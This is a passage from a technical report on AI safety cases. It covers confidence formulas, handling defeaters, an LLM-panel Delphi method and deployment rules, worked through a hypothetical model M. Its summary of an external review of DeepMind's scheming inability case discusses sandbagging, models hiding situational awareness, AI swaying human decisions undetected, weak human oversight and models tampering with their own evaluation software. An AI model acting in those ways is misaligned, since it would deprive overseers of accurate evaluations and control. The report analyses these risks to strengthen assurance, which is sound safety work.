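*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes several alternatives. An analyst can reduce the weight of less reliable sources before combining them, treat the conflicting part as "don't know", or keep it visible as a separate quantity. For a safety case, keeping the conflict visible seems best, because a board should know that its two sources disagree before it sees a single combined number. Treating the conflict as "don't know" is much safer than discarding it.

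### Does the top claim need both legs?

M's tests and the customer's report both concern whether M is capable, while legs A and B make different claims, so the two pairs have to be combined differently. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses "fusion" for combining evidence about the same claim, and recommends different methods depending on whether the sources are independent. It combines different claims using logic, with "and" if the conclusion needs all of them and "or" if any one is enough. The developer therefore needs to fuse the tests with the report, and to choose between "and" and "or" for the two legs.

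There is a good case for joining the legs with "or", since deploying M poses little risk from this task if either M cannot do it or the safeguards would stop anyone who tried. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls such arguments "alternative", because one leg preserves some confidence even if the other has none. It contrasts them with "complementary" arguments, in which each leg covers a different part of the claim and every leg is needed. Bloomfield and Littlewood reach a similar result for two legs that are strict logical proofs. The claim is certain if the assumptions of either proof are true, so the only doubt is whether both sets of assumptions are false.

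Assurance 2.0 nevertheless joins alternative arguments with "and", so that a developer cannot complete one and neglect the other. The rule also stops a developer from dropping a failed leg without saying so.

Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system with two redundant parts, A and B, either of which is enough for safety. The argument has to cover the cases where only A works, where only B works, and where both work, since they might interfere with each other. Arguing that the system is safe if "A works or B works" would let a developer argue only about A, although nobody knows in advance which part will be working.

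Bloomfield and colleagues allow one exception for supporting a positive claim. A reusable template may offer alternative arguments, for example that a light bulb will last because it is an LED or because its label guarantees enough hours. Each installation uses one bulb, so the developer needs to complete only the argument that applies to that bulb.

After the strong report, the probability that both legs' claims are true is about 51%, and that at least one is true, about 79%. The higher figure is the right one for estimating risk, because the developer would be wrong to treat M as dangerous merely because one of two protections might be missing. But it shouldn't be used to judge whether the safety case is complete, because the board approved the release on the basis of both legs, and nobody has shown that either would have been enough alone.

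If leg A fails, the developer may still be able to rely on leg B. It would have to remove leg A openly, rewrite the case with leg B as its only support, and submit that case for review. Relying on leg B alone is reasonable only if it supports the whole top claim and its evidence does not depend on anything that failed in leg A. M's leg B does not yet meet the second condition, so the developer would first have to retest the safeguards using elicitation at least as effective as the customer's.

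## Putting a number on the remaining doubt

A board deciding about M may ask how much confidence it should have in the safety case as a whole. The rules of Assurance 2.0 don't measure this, because they only mark each claim as true, false or unsupported. A closed case may rest on overwhelming evidence or on evidence that barely passed. Several researchers have therefore proposed ways to calculate confidence in the top claim.

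These confidence figures are calculated differently from the earlier estimate of a 21% chance that M is capable and its safeguards are inadequate. That estimate came from a model of how M, the tests and the safeguards affect one another. To get a confidence figure, assessors estimate how likely each of the argument's lowest claims is to be true, given its evidence. A formula then follows the argument's structure, combining these estimates step by step up to the top claim.

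### The product and sum-of-doubts methods

Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed two formulas for Assurance 2.0. Suppose a claim C follows from the subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and a side claim W. The product method multiplies the probabilities:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

This gives the chance that everything beneath C is true, provided the claims are independent or each probability already accounts for the truth of the others.

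The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability:

1 − P(C) ≤ [1 − P(W)] + [1 − P(S₁)] + … + [1 − P(Sₙ)]

The sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of 0 if the doubts add up to more than 1. With three claims at 90% each, it gives 70%, while the product method gives 73%.

Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence, but summing the doubts doesn't require it. The chance that at least one of several claims is false cannot exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false, however the claims are related.

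Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on one part of their cyber misuse case, the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They invented the inputs for illustration:

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
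| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh input is a confidence of 0.8 that the three steps follow one another without delay. The product of all seven is about 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0.

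To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs. These inputs cover only a small part of a safety case, and a case with 70 inputs would need about 99.93% confidence in each. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a claim like the third, which depends on whether executives would shut down a profitable product.

The results are this low partly because of the formulas. Each additional claim that is at all doubtful lowers the total, so a thorough case scores worse than a careless one, and deleting a branch of the argument raises the score. The formulas also leave out the possibility that the parent claim is true even if a subclaim is false. In this example, the developer could take two days to detect an attack and still meet the seven-day limit by updating the safety case faster.

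### Fitting the formula to the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support their parent. The table applies their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims support the parent | Formula | Result |
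|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities (here 0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| They remove the same doubts | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
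| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The result ranges from 0.55 to 0.997, so a reviewer should check the choice of formula at least as carefully as the inputs.

Whichever formula they use, Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by the confidence in the side claim. In one of their examples, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines code without running it. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the engineers are only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, the combined confidence drops to 89.5%, which is less than testing alone seemed to provide.

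They also rework the example from Barrett and colleagues. Each step in that example presupposes the one before, so the product is the right formula there. It gives about 22% before counting the final side claim.

M's two legs show how much the choice can matter. After the strong report, the earlier model gives a 57% chance that leg A's claim is true and a 73% chance that leg B's is. The last column of this table includes the effect of their shared elicitation:

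| | If the legs were independent | Minimum, however they are related | With the shared elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 42% | 30% | 51% |
| At least one is true | 88% | 73% | 79% |

In the second row, as in the earlier risk estimate, assuming independence makes M look safer than it is. The minimum is too pessimistic, but we can use it without knowing how the legs are related. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several formulas when the relationship is unclear, and building a Bayesian network by hand when it is complicated.

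### Asking a panel of language models

All of these formulas need probabilities as inputs. Barrett and colleagues tried to get them with the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds to reach a consensus.

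The researchers asked it about eight defeaters from a published template for a cyber inability case. It gave seven of them a 62–73% chance of being sustained, with the highest figure for the doubt that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation. It gave the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, only 19%. When they repeated the exercise ten times, the answers typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

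Before this, they had tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative, for example by answering every question with the overall rate at which events happen.

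The test also provides little evidence about defeaters. The Metaculus questions had definite answers, but it is unclear what would settle a defeater such as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", and the word "may" makes it easy to agree with. Similar answers across runs show that the method is repeatable, but it could still be inaccurate because 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

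The seven high figures are too close together to rank the defeaters, but they could support a rough judgement about the template. If even the 73% figure is about right, the chance that all eight defeaters are false is at most 27%, however they are related, so nobody should rely on the template as it stands. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would resolve most of these doubts with further work. For a specific doubt like the customer's report about M, reading the session log would be far more informative than polling a panel.

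### Does refuting a defeater raise confidence?

Barrett and colleagues also calculate how much refuting a defeater could increase confidence. One of their defeaters is that new types of attack have gone undetected for weeks in the past. If refuting it raised the first input from 0.6 to 0.85, confidence in the seven-day claim would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. However, they take no position on whether refuting a defeater should increase confidence or only restore it to its level before anyone raised the doubt.

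Diemert distinguishes three ways to treat defeaters. On the eliminative reading, refuting a defeater adds confidence. On the deductive reading, refuting a defeater only restores the confidence it took away. On the strict reading, any unresolved defeater, however weak, defeats the claim completely.

The argument that answering a defeater adds confidence rests on Bacon's idea that a claim becomes more credible when it survives attempts to refute it. In mathematics, however, a failed counterexample does not make a proof any stronger, which supports the view that answering a defeater only restores the confidence it removed. Diemert also points out that on the eliminative reading, a claim could reach full confidence without any direct support, which would make the score as easy to inflate as a Baconian count.

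Which reading is right depends on whether the earlier figure had already allowed for the doubt. Two defeaters in M's case give different answers:

- **The customer's report.** The strong report raised the chance that M is capable from 2.5% to 43%. If the server records show that another model did the work, the estimate returns to 2.5%.
- **The elicitation doubt.** The 2.5% already included a 10% chance that the elicitation had failed. If the developer had shown before the report that the elicitation worked, the estimate would have fallen to 0.06%.

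Refuting the first defeater restores confidence, while refuting the second raises it. Refuting a trivial doubt changes confidence very little on this approach, because the doubt had barely lowered the earlier figure.

### Rules for defeaters in a confidence score

Most formulas for calculating confidence don't account for defeaters. In 2024, Diemert, Millet and colleagues proposed twelve rules for including them in the calculation, one of which Diemert's dissertation drops as redundant. The rules use a scale of belief on which 0 means a claim is certainly false, 0.5 means nobody knows, and 1 means it is certainly true. Diemert prefers this to a scale that starts at "no confidence" because a strong defeater can show that a claim is false, not just uncertain.

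The remaining eleven rules amount to the following:

- Adding a credible defeater must lower belief in the claim it challenges.
- Refuting a defeater must raise belief in the claim or leave it unchanged, depending on the reading.
- Belief in a claim can reach the maximum only when no defeater against it remains unresolved.
- If belief in a defeater rises, belief in the claim must fall or stay the same, and the reverse if it falls. The same applies to claims that rebut a defeater.
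- A residual defeater must have its own belief value, which affects the claims above it. Assurance 2.0, by contrast, counts an accepted doubt as false.
- Analysts must be able to divide a defeater into smaller ones and weight defeaters by importance. They should also be able to mark which ones they have resolved.

Diemert shows how an existing method based on Bayesian networks can follow these rules. Each defeater has a weight w, and if the defeater is true, belief in the claim is multiplied by 1 − w. In one example, a claim with all its support in place has a belief of 0.80. A true defeater with a weight of 0.7 lowers this to 0.24, and a second with a weight of 0.8 lowers it to about 0.05.

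*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) introduces a language for describing confidence in words instead of exact numbers. Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range with soft edges. For example, "high" fully covers 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. Users write their own rules for combining these levels, such as "if the evidence is low, the claim is low". Under one rule in an example about a car's cruise control, refuting a claim's only defeater cannot by itself raise confidence in the claim above "high".

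Users write these rules, so nobody can verify them in advance. The software instead checks them against the twelve original rules immediately before each calculation. A rule that kept leg A at "high" no matter how credible the customer's report was should fail this check.

The check covers the direction of a change much better than its size. A rule could pass even if it lowered leg A only from "very high" to "high" after the developer had confirmed the report, although M would have shown that leg A is false. A reviewer still has to judge whether the rules make sense. Diemert and Weber argue that Certus makes this easier than methods with complicated mathematics, but acknowledge that they still need to study whether practitioners can use it and whether its results are trustworthy.

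### The case against the numbers

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed the twelve proposed methods mentioned earlier. They changed the inputs in the original authors' examples and showed that every method could produce implausible results. In one example, a system is judged safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Cutting confidence that the list is complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

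Some methods also let many strong subclaims hide a weak one. The average of nineteen subclaims at 99% and one at 10% is about 95%. With others, the result depends on how the analyst divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer, not an experiment or a historical study. Of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that a number could capture the reasoning behind a judgement, or that they could explain the result to decision-makers.

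Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from using one number both to judge whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first resolve the defeaters and check the logic, and calculate confidence only if the case passes. They would reject a subclaim with 10% confidence before averaging could hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas also handle the hazard list sensibly, because they multiply by the confidence that the list is complete. If that confidence is 85%, confidence in safety is 76.5%, and if it is 0.01%, confidence in safety is close to zero.

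The reply works for very weak claims but less well for moderately weak ones. Assessors might accept a subclaim that deserves only 70% confidence, and an average could then hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such claims to show up in the numbers, but reviewers would have to look at the individual figures as well as the total. They dismiss the example of the ten smaller subclaims as contrived, since each would deserve less confidence than the original. That is true, but assessors would have to lower their estimates by the right amount, and the report includes no experiment showing that they do.

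Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in their 2024 paper that the numbers' absolute values "carry little significance" and that the numbers are meant for comparing different arguments for a system, or different parts of one argument. The 2025 report treats numbers as a supplement to the logical checks, useful for deciding where more work would add the most confidence.

For M, this means the developer should not calculate a confidence figure for the top claim while the customer's report is open. Barrett and colleagues consider any earlier figure for a blocked claim meaningless until somebody resolves the defeater. A board slide listing "94% confidence, with one open defeater" for the case would therefore be misleading.

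Once the case is closed again, a figure could help the developer decide what to work on. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R:

R = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the yearly risk of serious harm from M is 0.1% if the argument is right and 10% if it is wrong. If P, the confidence in the argument, is 95%, the overall risk is about 0.6%, and five-sixths of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Raising P to 99% would cut the overall risk to 0.2%. Halving the 0.1% with better safeguards, with P still at 95%, would cut the overall risk only to about 0.55%.

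## Investigating a defeater until it is refuted, sustained or accepted

M's developer still has to investigate the customer's report and the doubt about elicitation. Each investigation can end in one of three ways. The developer may refute the defeater by showing that it is false. It may sustain the defeater by confirming the doubt, and then change M or the safety case. Or it may accept the defeater as a residual doubt because the risk is small enough to tolerate.

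A sustained defeater still needs attention after the developer fixes the problem, because it now challenges an argument that no longer contains the flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to handle this. The developer can mark the defeater as "addressed", which turns it into a comment, and add a note on the original problem and its solution. Alternatively, the developer can write a new argument showing that the doubt does not apply to the revised case. The new argument seems better for a serious defeater, because a reviewer can check it instead of trusting a label.

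### Which defeater to investigate first

If a system is already in use, a slow investigation leaves people exposed to the risk. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose an order. Defeaters that challenge a step of reasoning come first. Next are those that would force the widest changes if they turned out to be true, since such changes can make work on smaller doubts useless. A score ranks the rest:

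Priority = (probability that the defeater is true + impact) / effort

Each input runs from 0 to 1, and the developer can weight them differently. Impact is how much refuting the defeater would raise confidence in the top claim.

After the strong report, there is a 43% chance that M is capable and a 48% chance that the elicitation failed. Refuting either defeater would cut the combined risk by about 20 percentage points, so the order of investigation depends mainly on effort. If checking the customer's session takes an effort of 0.2 and a new round of elicitation takes 0.8, the scores are about 3 and 0.9, and the developer should start with the session log.

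The formula is flawed because it adds probability and impact, so a trivial doubt that is almost certainly true and easy to check could score 9 or more, well above the customer's report. Multiplying the two would avoid this. The method also assumes that defeaters are independent, but M's defeaters are not, because confirming the customer's report would be strong evidence that the elicitation failed.

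### What would settle the customer's report

| Finding | Outcome for the report | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Server records show that another model did the work | Refuted | Adds the records to the case as evidence |
| M repeats the task without the customer's help | Sustained | Changes M, narrows the claim or withdraws leg A |
| The log is inconclusive, and M fails 150 repetitions with the customer's setup | Possibly acceptable as a residual doubt | Assesses the remaining risk |
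| The log is missing, and nobody can recreate the setup | Still open | Keeps looking, with leg A still blocked |

Sustaining the report leads to more work than the table shows. If the developer retrains M to remove the ability, the developer would have to test again, because the 300 failed attempts were on the old version.

Narrowing the claim has a similar problem. Suppose M succeeds at the task only with a tool that the customer attached. The developer could narrow leg A to the claim that M cannot carry out the task without this tool. But the top claim covers everyone who uses M, so the narrower leg supports it only if the developer also stops customers from attaching the tool.

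In the third row, the probability that M is capable would fall to about 4% after 150 failures. The chance that M is capable and its safeguards are inadequate would be about 2%, up from 1.2% before the report. The developer could then reasonably ask to accept the doubt, but it would need to show that 2% is tolerable given the harm the task could cause.

None of these findings settles the elicitation doubt, which needs its own investigation.

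### Which doubts may remain

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, divide residual doubts into three kinds:

- **Deductiveness doubts** are about gaps in a step of reasoning. Engineers may design a system to withstand two faults because experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible.
- **Evidential doubts** are small, recurring worries about a type of evidence. Software that checks code may raise alarms that people have to review, and people sometimes make mistakes.
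- **Interior doubts** are about whether a logically valid step really applies to the system in question.

They show that the probability of the claim being false is at most the sum of the probabilities of these doubts:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

The developer can sometimes accept an interior doubt if the written justification for a step is merely unconvincing. But if somebody suspects that the step is actually wrong, the developer has to investigate the doubt rather than accept it, because the consequences could be serious.

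The logical rules treat an accepted doubt as false, so the developer has to justify ignoring it. For each doubt, it must show that the chance of having wrongly accepted it, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below a threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks by severity:

| Severity | Meaning | May it remain in the finished case? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold | No. The developer must eliminate or reduce it |
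| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the group is "manageable", meaning that its number and combined severity stay below the threshold |
| Negligible | Even many of the same kind stay below the threshold | Yes |

They suggest a rough guide for minor doubts: "10 might be OK, but not 100". The arithmetic supports this. If each doubt has a 0.1% chance of hiding a serious fault, ten add at most 1 percentage point to the risk, while a hundred could add 10. A developer that accepts doubts one at a time, each with a sensible explanation, may never notice the total risk.

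Bloomfield and Rushby leave the threshold to expert judgement, which the experts should document. The experts should also set the threshold before they assess any particular doubt. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release its system can choose a threshold just above the doubts that remain.

By these standards, M's developer cannot accept the elicitation doubt after the strong report, because a 48% chance that the test methods failed is a significant risk when both legs depend on those methods. The report also affects a doubt that the developer accepted before the release, that M might succeed too rarely for 300 attempts to reveal it. If the developer accepted that doubt because it relied on the safeguards to stop a rare success, it has to reconsider now that the safeguards are in question.

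### Assessing the risk of harms nobody has seen

Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for every residual doubt but gives no method for doing one. They ran into this problem with their cyber misuse case, in which the developer promises to detect new types of attack within a day. Suppose doubt remains about whether the monitoring is fast enough. To accept that doubt, experts must estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do. But the case relies on monitoring because nobody can describe these attacks in advance, so the experts have little to base an estimate on.

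Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other AI harms. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that a system or its surroundings can withstand harms that nobody predicted. This may reduce the damage, but somebody still has to use judgement to argue that the resilience is sufficient for an unknown harm. In M's case, the dangerous task is at least known, so experts can estimate how much harm misuse would cause.

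They also propose a fourth kind of residual doubt, "contextual", for external conditions that the developer cannot control. It is not clear that this is a separate kind, since the possibility of a third fault also comes from a system's surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby count it as a deductiveness doubt. The new label is still a useful reminder to look outside the system.

### Why outsiders should look for defeaters

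A developer's staff can follow all these rules honestly and still miss important doubts. Barrett and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people aim for a particular conclusion instead of an accurate one. Someone who hopes to show that a model lacks an ability may unintentionally choose tests that are unlikely to reveal it.

Barrett and colleagues propose that the developer make the strongest case for safety it can while other people try to find flaws in it. The developer does not have to be impartial, just as a defence lawyer does not have to be, because someone else argues the other side. They recommend three rounds of challenge, by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the case and by outside reviewers, with the developer revising the case after each round. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch.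 Someone involved in the review credited the evaluators' different mindset, including that they were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

The comparison with a trial is weak in one respect, because a prosecutor can usually obtain evidence that the defence would rather withhold, while an outside reviewer of an AI system often sees only what the developer publishes.

### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

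*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink, and at this stage they raised many of the doubts that they later developed. Then they checked the logic, weighed the evidence and built arguments against the conclusion.

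The case lacked some basic information. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The two would carry very different risks.

The review lists twenty defeaters and marks ten as already noted by DeepMind. DeepMind had acknowledged, for example, that an AI might act faster than its overseers and that economic pressure might lead a developer to weaken oversight. But it had not assessed the risk from the doubts it listed, so they did not meet the conditions for residual doubts. The reviewers' additions include the possibility that a model does not need to work out its situation for itself, because prompts, tools or leaked passwords may supply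 the information.

Besides the CrowdStrike outage, the reviewers offer a second counterexample to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. This example is weaker than the CrowdStrike outage because the loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

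DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, while its argument is about deliberate, covert harm. The premise would still be in doubt, because an AI that made such a change on purpose might not need exceptional stealth either.

The reviewers then asked how strongly DeepMind's tests supported its claims. They used verbal ratings because the tests overlapped and exact probabilities would have been highly subjective.

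| Ability | What the reviewers found | Support for the claim that the model lacks the ability measured by the tests | Support for the claim that it lacks the ability that matters in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Only two of the five tests gave meaningful support | Moderate | Weak |
| Situational awareness | Nine of the eleven tests checked whether the model would realise that it had to edit a configuration file | Moderate | Weak |

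The drop from moderate to weak is the review's most important result. DeepMind's tests mostly provided evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone on particular tasks, without the tools and memory it might have in deployment.

### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that the system is not safe enough, written to test the safety case. The reviewers wrote three fairly modest counter-cases, arguing that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause severe harm.

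The counter-case about evaluations has six parts, any one of which could undermine DeepMind's claim if it were strong enough. Apart from sandbagging and the narrow range of tests, the most serious objection is that a model may be aware of its situation and choose not to act on it. A test that records only actions cannot distinguish this from a lack of awareness. The reviewers also object that systems able to cause severe harm must typically have a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a black box. This is a very demanding standard for a case DeepMind expected to hold only for the near future, but the other objections do not depend on it.

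A separate counter-case concerns the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut it down. An AI can produce more than people can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake. Reviewers also get tired and come to trust automated work too much. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. If AI also helps to write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the system it is meant to control.

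The remaining counter-case is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Test results for one version may not apply after an update, and a model used internally might be able to tamper with the software that evaluates it. Managers may also give in to commercial pressure unless somebody has the authority to stop them. This counter-case would apply to almost any safety case built mainly on test results, so it is less useful than the other two for identifying the particular faults of DeepMind's argument.

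An outsider could write a short counter-case for M, arguing that neither leg supports the top claim because both rely on elicitation that the customer's report gives reason to doubt. The developer would then find it hard to answer the problem with leg A by pointing to leg B, as it could if the doubts were listed separately.

### How to read the review's findings

The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but a later version of DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The criticism is much more serious if DeepMind relied on the case to deploy the model, because a case that justifies a deployment has to resolve its defeaters, while a research paper can reasonably leave them for others to work on.

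The reviewers say the gaps reflect the current state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. They also commend DeepMind for releasing its evaluations and setting out its argument unusually clearly, which made their work possible.

DeepMind clarified its intended top claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply. The reviewers had less contact with DeepMind than METR, an evaluation organisation, had with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. Some of their doubts might have been easy to answer. For instance, DeepMind may have unpublished evidence about its oversight. The reviewers recommend several rounds of exchange, and say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing.

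### Changing the case in response

The safety case for the fictional robotics company, which two of the reviewers later worked on, shows how much a case can change when its writers take defeaters seriously. Barrett and colleagues withdrew DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. They replaced it with a plan for stricter checks on the code, backed by physical controls on the robots. They also defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, and limited the top claim to three months.

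The decision also changed. The company had wanted to know whether it could deploy the coding agent, but the revised case supports only a decision to fund more work on the controls, because there is no evidence for them yet. This is a sensible response to a case with many open defeaters, since the investigation can continue without anyone relying on the conclusion.

Only one of the eighteen defeaters on their list is settled, the one about the withdrawn assumption. One of the unsettled defeaters is that employees who keep using the agent may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues rate it as highly severe and say that neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve it. If they are right, the company can neither refute this defeater nor accept it under Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions. It would have to restrict how employees use the agent until the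 risk is small enough, or not deploy the agent.

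## Choosing a deployment rule when defeaters remain open

M's developer may need weeks to investigate the customer's report, and longer to resolve the doubt about elicitation. Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether current customers keep M and whether new ones get it. The safety case does not settle that decision, because an unsupported top claim means only that nobody has shown M to be safe. The developer also needs a deployment rule, and should choose it before anyone knows which decision it will lead to.

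### Six candidate rules

The strictest rule is to block the release until the developer has refuted every defeater or removed it by changing the system. Any gap in an argument might hide a serious flaw, and under this rule a developer facing commercial pressure has no discretion to misuse. However, hardly any real system could pass. M would have failed even before the customer's report, because no finite number of attempts, whether 300 or more, can exclude a rare success. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a finished case to keep doubts if the developer has justified accepting them.

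This leads to a second rule, which is to release the system once a named authority has accepted the remaining doubts as residual. Real systems can meet this rule, and a person who has to sign for a doubt has a reason to read the evidence first. But an executive who needs the release can accept almost any doubt, so the rule works only if the authority is independent and has set its threshold for acceptable risk in advance.

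The developer could instead release M if confidence in the top claim is above a fixed threshold, such as 95%. This rule combines all the doubts into one number and is easy to audit. But that number may be unreliable, and a fixed threshold requires the same confidence whether the possible harm is a nuisance or a catastrophe. The developer can address the second problem by including the size of the harm in the claim. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer still has to decide how confident it must be that the risk is below that level.

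The expected-value rule is to release if the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit. It is the only one of the six that directly counts the cost of withholding M, which may be considerable if security companies use M to stop attacks. If the harm would be H and the benefit B, the developer may release M when the probability of harm, p, satisfies

p × H < B

If the harm is 50 times the benefit, p must be below 1/50, or 2%. The rule's main weakness is that all three inputs are estimates made by the developer, who receives much of the benefit while other people suffer most of the harm.

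Under a more precautionary rule, the developer treats a danger as present unless the evidence rules it out. The developer can sometimes still release M by protecting it as if it could do the task, which avoids an argument about what M can do. The best defence of this rule is that unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. But nobody can rule out every danger that a critic might imagine, and evidence never brings the probability of a danger to zero, so somebody has to decide what counts as ruling it out.

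The last rule is to release in stages, giving M to a few users and adding more only if the investigation goes well. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a version of this for aircraft, which they call bootstrapping. On the first day, regulators need assurance only about the first few aircraft in their first few months, not about every aircraft of that type over its whole life. Safe operation then supports the next step. If engineers already have good reason to trust the design, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start, instead of a billion.

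Bootstrapping works less well for misuse. If an aircraft system fails, somebody will probably notice, but an attacker who gets M to do the dangerous task will not report it. A single success might also cause most of the harm that a full release would.

### Model M under each rule

The earlier calculations gave the chance that M is capable and its safeguards are inadequate. To apply the rules, we assume that harm follows whenever both are true, which is cautious because it might be that nobody tries to misuse M. Each confidence value in the table is 100% minus the resulting risk of harm.

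| Rule | Before the report (1.2% risk) | After the weak report (3.5%) | After the strong report (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refute or fix every defeater | Block | Block | Block |
| Named authority accepts what remains | Release | Block unless the authority accepts the new doubts | Block, because the risk is too large to accept |
| At least 95% confidence | Release (98.8%) | Release (96.5%) | Block (79%) |
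| Expected harm below expected benefit | Release | Block | Block |
| Danger present unless ruled out | Release only if a 2.5% chance that M is capable counts as ruling it out | Block until the safeguards pass a better test | Block until the safeguards pass a better test |
| Release in stages | Start with a few users | Add no users | Reduce or suspend access |

The strong report fails both numerical rules by a wide margin. The weak report passes the confidence threshold but fails the expected-value rule, because its 3.5% risk is below the 5% that the threshold allows but above the 2% at which expected harm equals expected benefit. A 95% threshold gives the same answers as the expected-value rule only if the harm is 20 times the benefit. A developer that uses the threshold for every danger therefore assumes this ratio for all of them, perhaps without noticing.

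M's pass before the report depends on the estimate that the elicitation had a 10% chance of failing. If that chance were above about 17%, the risk would exceed 2% and the expected-value rule would have blocked M from the start. A safety margin can allow for such errors. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and safeguards that people may get around. They find that developers often leave it out. If M's developer halved the 2% limit to add a margin, M would fail even at the original risk estimate of 1.2%.

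The precautionary rule is stricter than its wording suggests. Both legs rely on the same elicitation, so if M is capable, there is a 49% chance that the safeguards are inadequate. A developer that treats M as dangerous must therefore retest the safeguards before relying on them. It must also end the relaxed access for vetted security companies, unless it can justify that access for a model that can do the task.

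Staging helps a deployment pass the expected-value rule only if it reduces the potential harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. If a limited release brings 5% of the benefit and 5% of the potential harm, the harm is still 50 times the benefit and the limit is still 2%. To pass after the strong report, the potential harm would have to be less than about five times the benefit, so a stage with 5% of the full benefit could have only about 0.5% of the full potential harm. Careful vetting might achieve this, but simply admitting fewer users would not. Staging can also be worthwhile for what the developer learns, but most of the useful checks on M, such as repeating the task with the customer's tools, can be done without customers.

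The rules also respond differently to a larger harm and to a larger number of doubts:

| Rule | If the harm would be larger | If critics raise more doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Refute or fix every defeater | No change | Each doubt blocks the release until somebody clears it |
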